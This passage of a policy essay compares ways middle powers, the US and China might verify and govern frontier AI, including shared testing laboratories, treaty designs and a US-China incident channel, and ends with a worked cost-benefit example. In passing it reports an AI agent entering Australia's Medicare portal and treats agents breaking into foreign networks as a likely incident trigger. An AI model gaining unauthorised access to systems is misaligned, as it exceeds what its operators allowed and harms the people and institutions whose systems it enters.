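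The arrangement could start with similar national laws and a shared laboratory. A developer in California would send its new model to the laboratory and open its safety records to an auditor. Regulators in each country would receive the findings and allow the model or ask for changes. If they accepted each other's tests, the developer would need one evaluation instead of many, and countries without expert testers could rely on those that had them.

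For a hypothetical company with sales of €12 billion a year in these markets, a two-month delay for testing would cost about €2 billion in sales. Refusing the test would cost the full €12 billion every year. Most companies would take the test, particularly if failing it would warn them of an expensive accident. Some of their employees might welcome it. BetaKit reported that an unnamed policy advocate at the Ottawa meeting said people working on frontier models at American companies wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate", though this is second-hand.

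The plan uses the same market leverage as the coalition treaty but demands less. The coalition would restrict AI services by country of origin, so a careful American company would face restrictions because its government refused to join. Under a condition on market access, that company could comply even if its government stayed out. A safety standard that applies equally to domestic and foreign products is also easier to reconcile with trade rules than an embargo is.

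But Washington could prevent a company from complying. In September the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from Britain's institute. If it made the same request about a laboratory shared by Brussels, Delhi and Tokyo, a willing developer would have to choose between annoying its own government and losing those three markets. If the developer sided with Washington, regulators might have to keep a valuable model out of their own hospitals.

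Regulators also can't use market access to control a model that never goes on sale, as the EU's experience shows, and a secret military programme would not need foreign customers. Keeping a dangerous open-weight model out of official markets won't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

Even so, the middle powers could start this plan without waiting for anyone else. Participants would risk trade threats and slower access to the newest models, but they would gain evidence about foreign models that most governments cannot collect themselves.

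### The line between Washington and Beijing

The US-China dialogue is the only one of these arrangements that already exists. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead it. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first round took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade talks.

On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and further exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same two measures but does not use Trump's term "super intelligence".

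Experts disagree about when either side should use the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. If an agent entered a Chinese university's network and left without damaging anything, that would be a likely trigger for Triolo but probably not for Chan. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

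*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state-linked social media account 玉渊谭天, proposed that the Chinese and American governments set deadlines for reporting, specify what they would share and agree what should happen if one of them failed to report. It also said that more countries should be heard in discussions of AI, but did not propose a seat for any of them. By 17 November nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

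Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the two had also agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It would be very hard to verify, because an outsider could not tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

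Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. In his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman called that meeting "Yalta 2.0" and judged that the three had agreed on nothing significant. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. As far as press reports show, neither government had announced any results by the start of December.

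The channel could still benefit countries that aren't part of it. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack, and a phone call could prevent a war that would also hurt other countries. But the channel would not have helped Australia in June, when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal, because neither Washington nor Beijing would have had to tell Canberra.

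Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This could help with verification later if both learned to trust the same tests. But they could exchange methods without sharing results, and third countries would see neither the methods nor the results. Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

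### Which design suits which motive

| | Coalition treaty | MIRI's draft | Market condition | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Members, under a borrowed verification system | Treaty inspectors, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Shared laboratories and independent auditors | Nobody |
| Who faces inspection | Members at first, the superpowers if they join | All parties | Companies that want to sell in the markets | Nobody |
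| Who sees the evidence | Members, if they agree to share it | Mainly the technical body, Washington and Beijing | Regulators in the participating countries | The two governments, when one reports an incident |
| Who decides | Members, following penalties set in advance | A council that starts with two governments | Regulators in each market | Each government for itself |
| What a middle power pays | Retaliation, and an end to its own frontier projects | Limits on chips and research, and inspectors on site | Trade threats and slower access to models | Nothing directly |
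| What it gains | Pressure on both superpowers, and a vote | A worldwide halt, and perhaps access to computing | Independent evidence about foreign models | A lower risk of an accidental war |

MIRI's draft best suits a government whose motive is safety, if that government trusts the two leaders to check each other. The draft would restrict dangerous research everywhere, including in secret programmes, and a government that feared only runaway AI could accept having no seat on the council. If the superpowers refused to lead such a treaty, that government might consider the coalition, or settle for a market condition that at least covered the products its own citizens used.

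A middle power that fears foreign domination would probably favour the coalition treaty, which would give middle powers a vote and oppose American and Chinese superintelligence equally. Aguirre's version would suit a country with chip factories, while MIRI's council would put the two most feared governments in charge. Such a middle power might still dislike the ban on its own frontier projects. It would then prefer something like Macron's idea of pooling money and compute for an open model, and would use inspection only to slow the leaders down.

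A government motivated by access to AI has little reason to choose any of the four designs. ECFR proposes that middle powers share the cost of developing frontier models and pursue research the leaders may have neglected, such as AI for robots, which would give members technology to use and bargaining power. Among the verification designs, a market condition would be the easiest to adapt for such a government, because the shared laboratories could train each member's engineers. MIRI's draft also offers access to computing, but only for uses the council allows.

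The worked example has two invented states. State A, which mainly fears runaway AI, values an effective limit at 7 before costs, and State B, which mainly fears foreign rule, values it at 6.6. If American and Chinese retaliation raised the cost of joining the coalition from 3 to 5, and the coalition had a 40 per cent chance of success, joining would be worth 0.4×7 − 5 = −2.2 to A and about −2.4 to B, so both would stay out. Each would join only if it were about twice as worried as it is now about the danger it fears most.

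Suppose instead that a market condition costs only 1 and has a 60 per cent chance of success. It gives State A a third of the benefit of a full limit, because it covers products on sale. It gives State B only a tenth, because a government could still seek domination through a model it never sold. The condition is worth 0.4 to A and −0.6 to B. A state that fears runaway AI might therefore accept this weaker check now, while one that fears domination would still want a say in how the superpowers inspect each other.

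Middle powers could gain a say in verification by supplying neutral inspectors. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for grant proposals worth about $10 million, lists neutral verification of agreements among the possible roles for middle powers. A Swiss or Singaporean team might be allowed into an American data centre that would never admit Chinese officials, which would let at least one outside government see the evidence. However, the superpowers could limit what the team reported home, so its government might learn little more than whether both sides had passed.
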